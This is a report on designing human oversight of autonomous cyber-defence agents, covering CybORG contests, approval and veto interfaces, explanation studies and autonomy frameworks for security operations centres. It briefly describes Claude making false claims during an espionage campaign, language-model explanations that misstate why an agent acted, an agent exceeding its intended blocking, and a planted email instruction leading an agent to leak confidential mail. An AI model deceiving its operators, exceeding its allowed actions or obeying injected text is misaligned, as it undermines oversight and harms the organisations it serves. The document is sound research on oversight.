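| Defender in the second contest | Total score |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | −3,112 |
| Chooses actions at random | −2,016 |
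| Uses only the restore action | −824 |
| Organisers' trained agent | −95 |
| Second-placed entry, by Wolk and colleagues | −57 |

The defender that only restores machines does much better than one that does nothing, but it loses more than eight times as many points as the organisers' trained agent. Much of the skill is therefore knowing when to leave a machine running. An operator who approves or vetoes a restore has to make the same judgement.

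### The cost of restoring a machine

The example below follows one restore decision through three interfaces. It uses the rules of the fourth contest, set out in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, but the screens, limits and log entries are illustrative and do not come from Wettstein's thesis.

The network in this contest belongs to a military base and its headquarters. Time passes in ticks. Analysing a machine takes two ticks, removing malicious files three, restoring a machine five, and blocking traffic to another part of the network one.

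Suppose the software flags a suspicious connection on a workstation in a zone where a mission is under way. The alert could easily be false. Each piece of ordinary work has a 1% chance of triggering a false alert, and a full zone has 16 machines, so there could be one about every six ticks, or 80 in a game of 500 ticks.

During the mission, the defender loses 10 points each time a user in this zone tries to work on an unavailable machine. A restore can therefore lose the defender up to 50 points over five ticks. The defender also loses 10 points each time an attacker disrupts the zone, which takes two ticks.

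The operator could restore the workstation immediately or have the agent analyse it first. The following calculation assumes that the analysis is always right, that the user tries to work on every tick, and that an attacker, if present, causes one disruption during the analysis. Restoring immediately loses 50 points whether or not there is an attacker. Analysing first loses 60 points if there is an attacker (10 for the disruption and 50 for the restore) and none if there isn't. If the probability of an attacker is p, the expected loss from analysing first is 60p, which is less than 50 when p is below 5/6, or about 83%.

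An operator who sees only "Restore workstation?" cannot make this comparison. The screen also needs to show the estimate of p, how much harm downtime would do during the mission, and the option to analyse first.

### One decision through three interfaces

Like many other training simulators, CybORG advances only when a program submits an action. It then returns the result and pauses until the next submission. An interface with a human in the loop can therefore hold the agent's proposal for as long as the operator likes. The operator can approve the restore, refuse it or choose the analysis instead.

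The pause makes human approval look better than it would be on a live network. If a tick represented ten seconds and the operator took a minute to decide, an active attacker could cause three disruptions in that time, and the defender would lose 30 points. The paused simulation deducts no points for the delay. A fairer version would let the attacker keep acting while the operator reads.

Refusals cause another problem because developers usually train these agents in games where the simulator carries out every action the agents choose. If the operator refuses the restore and the next observation looks the same, an agent with no memory of the refusal will probably propose the restore again. The interface has to suppress the repeated proposal for a while or tell the agent about the refusal, and it should show the proposal again if new evidence appears.

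With a human on the loop, the simulation must run slowly enough for a person to follow, such as one tick every ten seconds. The screen might show "Restoring workstation 4 at the next tick unless cancelled". The supervisor must cancel before the interface submits the action, because TTCP's rules don't let anyone cancel an action once the agent has chosen it. The agent must also finish one action before starting another. A mistaken restore therefore leaves the user without the workstation for five ticks and keeps the zone's only defender busy, even if a real attack begins nearby.

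The supervisor can correct some actions more easily than others. If the agent wrongly blocks traffic, a separate action allows it again, so the supervisor could safely review many firewall changes after they take effect. The supervisor needs the chance to veto a restore before it happens, because no action reverses it.

When the human is out of the loop, they set limits before the game starts. For instance, the agent might have to analyse a machine before restoring it, and be limited to restoring three machines in a hundred ticks. A small program between the agent and the simulator can enforce these limits by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one. The log should record both actions, otherwise an investigator might mistake the replacement for the agent's choice.

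Nobody could follow such a run at full speed. TTCP gives each contest entry three hours to complete 100 games of 500 ticks, or about a fifth of a second per tick for all five defending agents. When researchers run the evaluation on their own computers, the program writes the agents' actions and observations to text files at the end. The contest server extracts only the average reward, which doesn't show whether the agent restored the workstation because of a false alarm.

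| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Alert, estimated costs and alternatives | The next action and a countdown | Limits before the run and logs after it |
| When the simulation waits | Until the person answers | For a fixed time each tick | Never |
| What the person can change | The action itself | The action, until submission | The limits for the next run |
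| What the log adds to the agent's action | Approval, refusal or substitution | Veto, or a veto period that lapsed | Limits in force and any action they blocked |

The designer of any of these interfaces must also choose where the display gets its information. The simulator's data show exactly which machines the attacker controls, but the agent receives only what it could plausibly detect. If the operator's map shows the simulator's data, the operator can catch mistakes that nobody could catch on a real network. If it shows only the agent's observation, the operator will miss whatever the agent fails to detect. A realistic test would give the operator the agent's observation and a few independent sources, such as a phone call from the workstation's user.

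The decisions would be different in the offensive operations that Wettstein studied. In the fourth contest, an attacking agent can scan a machine in one tick with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or in three ticks with a 25% chance. A patient attacker may lose very little by waiting for a person's approval, so human approval could be more practical in offence than in defence. Actions are harder to reverse in offence, because the attacker can withdraw from a machine but can't make the defenders forget an alert.

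### Explanations written by language models

Wettstein also explored using large language models to explain what an autonomous cyber system has done. A readable sentence helps an operator who would otherwise see a row of ones and zeros. But the sentence can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without correctly identifying what determined the action.

One of the agents that Wolk and colleagues entered in the second contest illustrates the difference. It consists of seven separately trained models. Each model votes for an action, and the agent takes the action with the most votes, using the models' earlier test scores to break ties. Suppose a similar agent is defending the workstation, and four models vote to restore it, two to analyse it and one to do nothing. A record of the computation would contain the observation, the seven votes, the version of each model and the winning action.

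A separate language model given only the observation and the winning action could write, "The agent restored the workstation because a suspicious connection suggested that an intruder had taken control." This plausible explanation omits the three votes against restoring. Even with the votes, the language model would have to guess why each model voted as it did, because those reasons are spread over a large set of learned numbers and not stored as sentences.

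The explanation could be right about the network but wrong about why the agent acted. For example, an intruder may have taken control of the workstation, but the agent may have restored it only because it had learned to restore whichever machine raised the latest alert. An operator who believes the explanation will expect the agent to recognise intruders, and will trust the agent too much when there are many false alarms.

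Developers can test an explanation by changing what it cites and running the agent again. If they delete the suspicious connection from the agent's observation and the agent still restores the workstation, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. They should also change what the explanation leaves out. If the agent stops restoring the workstation when they delete only the alert on a neighbouring machine, the explanation has missed an important cause.

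These tests could finish while the operator reads the proposal. The seven-model agent took an average of 6.67 milliseconds per decision, so it could respond to a hundred altered observations in about 0.7 seconds. The results would need careful interpretation. If two pieces of evidence are each enough to trigger a restore, removing only one changes nothing. Some altered observations may also describe a network that could never exist, and the agent's response to them is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

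Sometimes the language model makes the decision itself. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes experiments in which language models defended a CybORG network and returned an action and a reason for it at every step. The same model chooses and explains the action, but its explanation may still not reflect why it made that choice. A language model writes text in order, so a reason written after the action cannot have influenced the action. A reason written first can influence the action but may still omit something that mattered.

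In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers could check Claude's false claims about stolen credentials by trying to log in. A false statement about why a model chose an action is harder to catch, because the operator has no equally direct test. It also does more damage in an action record, because an investigator may read it months later, after the developers have replaced the model and can no longer rerun the decision.

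Researchers can study an agent's behaviour without asking a language model to explain it. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analyses two agents from the second contest by simplifying the network's possible states and the available actions, then tracking important events. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents an interactive display, built because the reward alone does not show what an agent does. For example, two defenders may lose the same number of points, one by restoring healthy machines and the other by leaving infected ones alone. A display of their actions would show the difference.

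Anyone can check event histories and displays against the log. They show that the agent restored the workstation three ticks after an alert, but the operator still has to work out whether the alert caused the restore. An interface could also include a generated explanation, as long as it labels the explanation as an interpretation and links each factual statement in it to a log entry.

### From a simulator to a live network

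The prototypes are good evidence that designers don't need a different autonomous system for each control relationship. This is not very surprising in a simulator that stops after every action, where the same proposed action can wait for an answer, wait for a timer or go straight through. The result is still useful, because an organisation could move a system from approval to supervision without replacing it. But the prototypes do not show that operators would notice a bad restore in any of the three modes, or that they would do better with one interface than another.

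Faults in the simulator could affect such a comparison. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that the version of CybORG used in the second contest sometimes omitted successful break-ins from the defender's observation. It also gave inconsistent rewards, because only some types of break-in reliably lowered the score. When a break-in was omitted, an operator would see a healthy workstation and reasonably refuse to restore it, and the score might not reflect the mistake. Emerson and colleagues released a corrected version, so anyone who compares interfaces should report which version they used.

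Restoring a machine is also simpler in CybORG than in practice. TTCP's rules list no chance of failure for a restore, while a real one can stop halfway or reinstall a copy that is already infected. According to *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), CybORG lacks some of the actions available to human defenders. An operator may therefore approve a restore only because the simulator doesn't offer a better option.

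The agents become less dependable when conditions change. Wolk and colleagues tested their agents on networks that differed from the training network, and every approach did worse. The agents' overall performance also dropped against an unfamiliar attacker, even though that attacker was less efficient than the ones in training. A supervisor is most valuable in these situations, so a trial on the familiar network could make all three interfaces look safer than they are. Operators might also learn to trust recommendations that will get worse when the network next changes.

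An emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines, would be a more demanding test. The fourth version of CybORG includes a way to test trained agents on virtual machines hosted by Amazon, according to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*. Emulation is too slow for most training. Wolk and colleagues cite an earlier project in which one game on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes, so a million games would take years. That length is convenient for a trial with people and close to the 20-minute runs in Emge's experiment. During such a trial, the attacker would keep working while the operator read the screen, and restoring a machine would take real time.

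## Experiments on what an agent should show and explain

A good explanation could lead an operator to trust the agent more, understand it better or make better decisions, and any of these can happen without the others. An analyst may trust a false explanation, or may understand exactly why the agent asked to isolate the payroll server and still answer too late. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate the agent, and performance by counting correct decisions. They usually measure understanding by asking people to predict what the agent will do, but most of the studies below do not measure it.

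### When less explanation earned more trust

Allyson Hauptman, an Army cyber officer and one of the researchers behind *Grand Challenges*, studies AI agents as members of security and networking teams. In 2024 her group published a two-part study of an agent that looks after network infrastructure. The first part was an online experiment with four versions of the agent, each combining low or high autonomy with low or high explainability. Participants rated the agent as more trustworthy and more competent when it explained less.

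The ratings don't show that the longer explanations failed. An explanation that reveals what an agent doesn't know should lower trust in it, and an operator who trusts it less may be better at catching its mistakes. The longer explanations may also have been tiresome to read. Ratings of trust and competence can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they measure what people thought of the agent, not whether they could tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

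In the second part, participants joined design sessions on how an agent's explanations should change as it becomes more autonomous. What the agent should explain, and when, depended on what its teammates needed to know. *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (Hauptman, 2025) reports that participants wanted the agent to communicate through the team's existing channels. They said separate updates would arrive out of step with the team's work, add mental load to demanding jobs, and make the agent seem like just another tool.

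For the payroll server, this would mean posting the proposed isolation in the chat where the night shift already discusses incidents. The chat can't replace the action record, because messages scroll away and people can delete them. An intruder with a stolen account may also be reading the chat, so the security team needs a private channel for anything that would alert the intruder.

Hauptman also warns, based on her group's other work, that explanations generally raise trust but can lower it if they are too detailed or too frequent. She recommends that explanations match the team's usual platform, format and frequency. This is sensible advice for getting a team to accept an agent, but it is less helpful for deciding what the agent should say when the team's habits are bad, for example when the night shift has stopped reading the incident chat.

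### Fitting the explanation to the time available

Hauptman notes that people's situation awareness falls as an agent's autonomy rises. They therefore depend more on the agent's explanations but have less time to read them before it acts.

When a human is in the loop, the explanation can be fairly long because the system waits for the analyst's answer. It should cover the evidence, the missing evidence and the alternatives. Details that wouldn't change the answer belong on a second page, since an intruder has more time to act while the analyst reads.

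With a human on the loop, the veto window limits how long an explanation can be. Suppose the analyst has sixty seconds and needs twenty to decide and respond. At about four words a second, they can read 160 words in the remaining forty seconds. If four notices arrive together, that leaves 40 words for each, so each notice should start with the action, the deadline and whether anyone can reverse it. "Payroll server goes offline at 02:11:40. Payroll run in progress. No access to backup schedule" is 15 words long and includes the fact most likely to justify a veto.

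With a human out of the loop, nobody reads the agent's explanations as it acts. A supervisor who arrives in the morning to forty separate explanations will probably skim them. The interface could group the routine isolations under the rule that authorised them and put the unusual ones first, such as an isolation that failed or one that used up the night's limit. Each entry should still link to the full record.

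These layouts follow from the time available. The 2024 ratings don't show that they would improve decisions.

### Changing the level of autonomy during an incident

A fixed level of autonomy may suit one part of an incident and not another. *Adapt and Overcome* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2023) asked 103 people to judge ten short written scenarios about an AI teammate's autonomy in incident response, with the details varied systematically (a factorial survey). The researchers then interviewed 22 of the participants about how an adaptive agent would affect the team's performance and cohesion.

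The study proposes allowing the agent more autonomy in phases of the team's work cycle that follow formal procedures and have predictable tasks, and less when the team has to improvise. Incident responders in the study suggested that an AI teammate could identify indicators of compromise and apply them in an intrusion prevention system in real time. An indicator of compromise is a trace of an attack, such as an internet address an intruder is known to use. Once a team has agreed on what counts as an indicator, blocking it is a formal, repetitive task.

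Applied to the payroll network, the proposal might look like this.

| Phase | Predictability | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitoring | High, with written rules for known attacks | Isolates single workstations, subject to veto |
| First hour of an unfamiliar intrusion | Low | Gathers evidence and waits for approval |
| Containment under an agreed plan | High again | Blocks listed addresses without asking |
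| Rebuilding machines | High, with a checklist | Waits for approval before erasing anything |

The last row deliberately departs from the proposal. Rebuilding a machine can be highly predictable, but it permanently erases evidence. A team would need to consider both predictability and potential harm, because predictability indicates how often the agent will be right but is a poor guide to how much harm it does when it is wrong.

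A change in the level of automation can also reverse the effect of not answering a request. Suppose the analyst doubts a request to isolate a workstation and leaves it unanswered, which keeps the workstation online. If the system then switches to acting unless vetoed, leaving the request unanswered lets the isolation go ahead.

The interface therefore has to announce what changes, what stays the same, who decided, when the change ends and what happens to pending requests, rather than just "autonomy: high". For example, a notice could read, "From 02:30, the system isolates workstations unless vetoed within sixty seconds. Servers still need approval. The incident lead ordered this change, which ends at 04:00. Two earlier requests still need approval." The screen should also keep showing the current level, because an analyst who comes back from a break at 02:40 will have missed the notice.

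The system should be able to lower its autonomy immediately, but should raise it only after the operator acknowledges the change. Otherwise it could take on more authority while nobody is watching. However, if the operator has fallen asleep, the system will keep waiting for approval during an attack. A team that finds this risk too high can authorise the increase in advance for particular kinds of attack. The team should choose the trigger carefully, since an intruder who knows that calm conditions raise the agent's autonomy can try to make the network look calm.

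Another open question is who should choose an agent's level of autonomy. Hauptman cites research in which team performance rose sharply when the team could modify an agent's autonomy. This supports giving people control over the level, but it doesn't show that an agent would choose well for itself. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that more autonomy can help or harm, depending partly on how smoothly responsibility shifts and whether the person can maintain awareness.

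*Adapt and Overcome* measured people's opinions of an adaptive agent, which are useful for finding out what a team would accept. Participants read the agent's level of autonomy in a vignette, so the survey could not test whether an analyst on a night shift would notice it among other alerts.

### Showing the attacker's likely next move

An interface can also show a forecast and leave the decision entirely to the operator. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) tested such a display in a game on an attack graph, a map of the weaknesses in a cloud system (nodes) and the ways an attacker can exploit them (lines). The graph had six nodes, each holding a different amount of data. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one node to defend while an automated attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded if the player had defended a different node.

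The attacker was a Deep Q-Network, a program that learns by trial and error which moves lead to the highest reward. At first it chose most of its moves at random, then relied more on what it had learned as the game went on.

Eighty people finished the game, 40 in each version. All of them saw the graph and a table of payoffs, and after each round they saw the attacker's move and their own reward. One version also printed probabilities on the lines of the graph. The software calculated each probability by taking every move the attacker might make, multiplying the chance of that move by the chance that it would lead to a given next state, and adding up the results:

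P(next state, given the defence) = sum over attacker's moves of P(move) × P(next state, given the move and the defence)

The display showed probabilities without recommending a node, so players had to make the decision themselves from those probabilities, whereas Emge's iPad users could accept the machine's choice.

A combined number of this kind can hide how likely the attacker is to choose each target. Suppose the attacker has a 60% chance of choosing the file server, where the exploit has a 30% chance of working in the graph, and a 40% chance of choosing the mail server, where the exploit has a 60% chance. The products are 18% and 24%, so the mail server looks more exposed. But in this game an undefended target always falls, so if both servers hold the same amount of data, the player should defend the file server because the attacker is more likely to choose it. Showing the two probabilities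 separately would avoid the problem.

The main measure was the share of data protected, averaged over the 40 rounds. It was 0.859 with the forecasts and 0.853 without them. The difference of 0.006 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.019 (p = 0.33), so the study found no reliable improvement. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker moved at random only about 8% of the time, the difference was 0.015, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.044.

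The score left little room for improvement. At most one of the six nodes could fall in a round, so most of the data stayed safe even after a bad choice. If both sides chose nodes at random, the player would miss the attacked node five times out of six and lose an average of a sixth of the data each time, for an average score of 1 − (5/6 × 1/6), or about 0.861. Both groups scored almost exactly that. They may still have played better than chance, because the attacker learned to choose its targets, but the average score isn't enough to tell. A count of how often players defended the attacked node would have been easier to interpret.

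The study was also too small to find a modest benefit. With 40 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, but the observed difference was about 0.22. Aref and colleagues estimate that they would need about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3.

Players with the forecasts finished in a median of 255 seconds, compared with 342 for players without them. They may have used the probabilities to narrow their attention, or followed them without much thought. Either could produce the same score because the game's forecasts were not deliberately wrong. In a real attack, the two behaviors would have very different consequences. Aref and colleagues suggest including some inaccurate forecasts, which should lower the scores of players who follow them blindly. The study also did not assign players randomly. Workers on Mechanical Turk,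 the marketplace that supplied HaCRS with its helpers, picked one of two listings, so faster workers may have chosen the version with forecasts.

Players reacted strongly to the previous round, whether or not the graph showed forecasts of the attacker's next move. With the forecasts, they chose the same node again 36% of the time after a successful defence and 13% of the time after a failure. Without them, the figures were 27% and 8%. Random choice would repeat the node about 17% of the time. The study reports no measure of trust and no test of whether players understood the forecast probabilities.

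### Professional analysts and false explanations

The participants in the game worked in software and IT services, but they were paid only a few dollars for a few minutes of play, so they had little reason to study the graph. Players with forecasts spent a median of about six seconds per round. Trained operators have knowledge that can make an explanation unnecessary or help them spot a false one. They also have habits that new participants wouldn't, such as clearing easy alerts quickly.

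*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's phishing agent with 167 professional security analysts. Phishing emails trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The analysts had to sort 25 emails that employees had reported. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The first worked without the agent and received the emails in random order. The second saw the agent's verdict on each email, with a short reason available, and received the emails with those it classified as malicious at the top. The third received the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that an agent was involved.

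The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added some mistakes. To create a missed attack, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation written for a real one. Each analyst's queue contained one such miss and one false alarm. The analysts with the agent learned beforehand that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and about 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.

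Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and reasons overlooked 46% of the attacks it had missed, while those working alone overlooked 17% of the same kind of email. The false explanations probably contributed, but the trial doesn't separate their effect from that of the verdicts. Email order may also have mattered, because analysts with the agent reached the attacks it had missed only after the emails it had flagged. Comparing the second and third groups on these emails would help separate the effect of order.

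Relying on the agent did reduce false alarms. Analysts with the agent correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails that it had also cleared, compared with 65% for analysts without it. With 19 of these emails in each queue, that is about four fewer false alarms per analyst, but analysts with the agent also missed 0.29 more attacks each. Relying on it was still reasonable unless a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms, as it would on many networks.

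Bono concludes that analysts should see only the emails the agent considers malicious, since they mostly agree with it about the others. He estimates that they would then find 3.1 times as many attacks per minute if the agent were 80% accurate and a fifth of the emails were malicious. But they could no longer catch the attacks the agent misses. If the agent catches four of the five attacks in a queue and analysts confirm 88% of those four, they find about 70% of all the attacks. If they also review the rest of the queue and catch 54% of the agent's misses, they find about 81%.

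In the trial, professionals who saw the agent's wrong verdicts and reasons missed more attacks than those working alone. The trial measured accuracy and time, so it does not show whether the professionals trusted the agent in general or understood how it worked.

The form of an explanation may also matter. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. The first showed the software's confidence as a bar, and the second gave its reasoning in two or three sentences. The third, a counterfactual explanation, described what would change the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth showed the confidence bar and let the user open the written reasoning.

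| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The counterfactual took people the longest and felt like the most work, but they made better decisions with it than with the bar or the written reasoning alone. Written reasoning was fastest, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. An interface could therefore show a short summary first, then let the analyst test what would change the answer before a hard-to-reverse action.

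The last column, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", shows how much people said they trusted the software in a questionnaire. It doesn't show how well their trust matched the software's accuracy, which is what calibration means. Testing that would require comparing people's trust when the software was right with their trust when it was wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the software was wrong, and the study had no condition without an explanation. Each person judged only four alerts with each kind of explanation, so the 17-point gap between the top and bottom rows is about 16 decisions out of 96. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and warns that larger field studies are needed.

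Studies with professionals are still scarce. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents, and report that most were done in laboratories and had limited relevance to real settings. Hauptman writes that most research on human-AI teams has used low-risk or gaming settings.

Bono's result is better evidence for what a live system should show than the ratings in Hauptman's experiment or the scores in the attack-graph game, because he used professionals, random assignment and planted errors. But he tested only email sorting, where an analyst can spend a few minutes on each message and nothing changes in the meantime. A stronger test for the payroll server would give night-shift analysts a mix of accurate and false explanations during an ongoing attack. Before each action, the researchers could ask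 the analysts what the system would do if the backup schedule became available. The answers would show how well the analysts understood the system, and their vetoes would show whether they used that understanding.

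## Security operations centres: setting autonomy action by action

A security operations centre is the team and tools an organisation uses to detect and respond to attacks on its network. Sorting reported emails is only one of its many tasks, and its managers have to decide how far software may act on its own in each. For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts about how they would decide. Sixteen were chief information security officers, and the group averaged 15 years in the field.

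The interviewers explained a five-level autonomy scale, similar to Sheridan and Verplank's but shorter. The experts then chose a level for each task in their own work.

| Level | What the system does | When experts chose it | Tasks they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision support | Gathers information and recommends | The task needs context, creativity or personal responsibility | Risk assessment, writing policy |
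| 2. Approval | Proposes an action and waits | Suits software, not urgent, possibly far-reaching | Patching, isolating infected machines |
| 3. Veto | Acts unless a person objects | Far-reaching and hard to reverse | Storage management |
| 4. Act and inform | Acts, then reports | Urgent and reversible | Firewall configuration, detecting phishing |
| 5. Full automation | Acts without reporting | Routine, with minor consequences | Handing out user privileges, detecting malware |

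### What moved experts from one level to another

The experts first considered whether software or a person was better suited to the task, how urgent the task was, and how much they trusted the tool. They then weighed the risks of letting the tool act against the benefits. The risks depended on how often the tool was wrong, how far the damage could spread, and whether anyone could undo it.

Experts favoured more autonomy for urgent tasks and for reversible ones. When an attack would be damaging and the response could be undone, they would rather software acted too quickly than a person hesitated. One security architect said that ransomware sometimes breaks out less than an hour after the first infection. Experts were more cautious about automating an action that could shut down a whole company than one that affected a single workstation, and more cautious still in hospitals and critical infrastructure.

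These factors sometimes conflict. Isolating an infected machine is urgent and usually reversible, so by the experts' reasoning it could belong at level 4, but they listed it as a task that needs approval. Their answer probably depended on which machine they had in mind, because "isolation" covers both isolating a laptop, which inconveniences one person, and isolating the payroll server, which may delay everybody's wages.

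Roch and colleagues report that the experts seemed to have difficulty understanding the veto level or applying it to tasks, and the summary of the experts' answers lists only storage management at that level. The wording may have contributed, because the scale describes a system that executes its choice while the operator can "correct and veto", which could mean stopping the action beforehand or repairing it afterwards. Veto is also an odd choice for irreversible actions such as deleting data, because the system will go ahead if the supervisor is away from the screen.

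The tasks at level 5 are more worrying. A wrongly granted privilege can do a lot of damage, as in the payroll example, where the intruder spread with an administrator's password. At level 5 the system grants privileges without telling anyone, and intrusion detection software may classify the new account as legitimate.

Experts would build trust in a tool much as they would in a new employee, by starting it on less important tasks, watching it closely and giving it more freedom if the results were good. Seven of the 27 said they did not trust AI. One head of security said his rule was "never trust, and verify". Roch and colleagues warn that such a rule may make a system respond too slowly.

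The interviews are better evidence of how managers reason than of which autonomy levels work. The experts still regarded AI as hypothetical for most of their daily tasks. Most of them also set policy and do not answer approval requests at night, so they may underestimate how long an approval takes or how carelessly a tired analyst gives one.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026) turns this kind of judgement into a written grant of authority. In a summary published by SANS, a security training organisation, he gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would be too strict for reading or too loose for deleting.

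The matrix therefore sets an autonomy level for each of five kinds of action. Reading leaves data unchanged but may expose it. Writing, which includes isolating a machine or disabling an account, can be reversed, but with some disruption. Sending a message cannot be undone. Spending can use up a budget before anyone notices, and deleting may be permanent.

The levels run from "manual", where a person does the work, through "advisory" and "supervised" to "conditional" and "independent". A supervised agent needs approval for each action. A conditional agent acts within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. An independent agent acts alone, and a person audits it later. Zeltser considers the step from supervised to conditional the biggest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval each time.

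Each row of the matrix covers one workflow. A row for the software on the payroll network might look like this.

| Decision | Entry for "contain a suspected intruder" |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read logs: independent. Isolate a workstation: conditional, at most five an hour. Isolate a server: supervised. Email anyone outside the security team: supervised. Buy storage for evidence: conditional, at most $200 a night. Delete files: supervised |
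| Accountable person | The head of security, by name and title |
| Gate | The night analyst approves; the on-call manager covers absences; either can reconnect a machine |
| Remaining risk | A wrong isolation halts work until somebody notices |
| What reopens the decision | Two wrong isolations in a quarter, a new version of the model, or 30 November |

This example splits the "write" class in two because it is too broad. The same command reconnects a laptop or the payroll server, but it does not undo a missed payday. Zeltser's test for approval partly accounts for this difference. He tells security leaders to compare how far a mistake would spread with how fast they can reverse it, and to let the agent act alone only when reversal is fast enough.

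A team can also change the action so that it passes the test. If the phishing agent quarantines messages instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. This is better than asking an analyst to approve hundreds of deletions, but it works only if someone notices a missing message before it is deleted from quarantine.

Setting autonomy levels separately for each action can hide what an agent could do by combining actions. Suppose an agent is allowed to read every mailbox and send email without approval. An attacker who plants an instruction in one message might get the agent to copy confidential mail to an outside address. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, so the accountable person also needs to review the agent's permissions together.

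### Track records and expiry dates

In Zeltser's scheme, an agent earns autonomy through its record and holds it only until a fixed date. The example in the SANS summary withdraws autonomy if the agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. Such a count limits the total harm, but the team can learn little about the agent's accuracy from it without also knowing how many messages the agent removed. Two mistakes are 10% of 20 removals but 0.01% of 20,000. The count also omits undiscovered mistakes.

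A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The analyst in an earlier example approved sixty isolations in a month, and all of them were correct. Software that is wrong 2% of the time would still have about a 30% chance (0.98^60) of getting sixty right in a row. That record is perhaps enough to let the software isolate laptops without approval, but not the payroll server, where one mistake would do far more damage.

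A significant change to the agent's model or version is also a reason to reopen the decision, since autonomy was granted based on the old one's record. If a supplier updates the model behind a cloud service without telling the customer, the customer won't know to do this, and the new software will keep the old software's autonomy.

When a grant expires, any level above supervised drops to supervised until the accountable person renews the grant. The expiry date keeps a forgotten permission from lasting for years. But if a grant expires at midnight on 30 November, software that used to isolate workstations by itself will start waiting for approval, possibly with nobody on shift to give it. The interface should warn the head of security some days ahead and show the night analyst which actions will start to need approval.

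### A formula that ties autonomy to trust

The matrix leaves the level to a named person's judgement. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose calculating it. Their autonomy score A runs from 0 (manual) to 1 (fully autonomous):

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability (E), past performance (P) and certainty (1 − U, where U is its uncertainty). Human involvement is the remainder, 1 − A.

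For example, isolating the payroll server might have a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.9, which average 0.75 when weighted equally. If the system scores 0.2 for explanation, 0.5 for performance and 0.5 for certainty, and all three count equally, trust is 0.4. Autonomy is then 1 − 0.75 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.55, which falls in the framework's level 2, where the system waits for approval.

If the developers improve only the explanations, from 0.2 to 0.8, trust rises to 0.6 and autonomy to 0.70. This is level 3, where the system acts by itself and analysts supervise, yet its decisions are no more accurate. Given Bono's results with false explanations, it seems unwise to let explanations count towards autonomy without checking whether they are true.

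The formula's more basic problem is that when trust reaches 1, the second bracket becomes zero and A equals 1 whatever the risk. A fully trusted system could therefore wipe the payroll database without human approval. In Zeltser's matrix, a good record can support a higher level of autonomy, but it doesn't make a deletion reversible. The formula has no separate term for reversibility or urgency, although both changed the answers of Roch's experts.

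The formula also has smaller gaps that would cause problems for anyone building it into a product. Level 2 ends at 0.6 and level 3 starts at 0.7, so a score of 0.65 has no level. If both weights are 1, a complex, risky task with no trust scores −1, which is off the scale. The framework is also supposed to set trust thresholds for particular tasks, but its table gives only "high" for blocking a known malicious address, "medium" for sorting phishing emails and "low" for investigating an unknown flaw.

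Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on a language model, in exercises on a simulated port. Four attackers tried to disrupt depth sensors, a conveyor belt and an autonomous train, while ten defenders worked with the assistant through a chat channel. CyberAlly first sorted alerts for people to check and later isolated machines under supervision. Analysts sometimes had to reverse blocks that CyberAlly was not meant to make.

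The case study reports that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. It describes no parallel team working without CyberAlly, so practice and better-tuned tools could account for some of the improvement. The analysts gave the assistant more freedom as they came to rely on it, much as Roch's experts said they themselves would. However, the case study gives no values of A or T from the exercises, so it does not test the formula.

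### Microsoft Defender: settings, approval queue, history and undo

A written grant has an effect only if the product can enforce it. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects an organisation's computers, has an automated investigation feature that examines alerts and removes what it judges to be malicious. CIAOPS's *Defender for Endpoint remediation levels* (2022) lists its five settings:

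- no automated response
- approval for all folders
- approval for all folders except temporary ones
- approval for core folders only
- full automation

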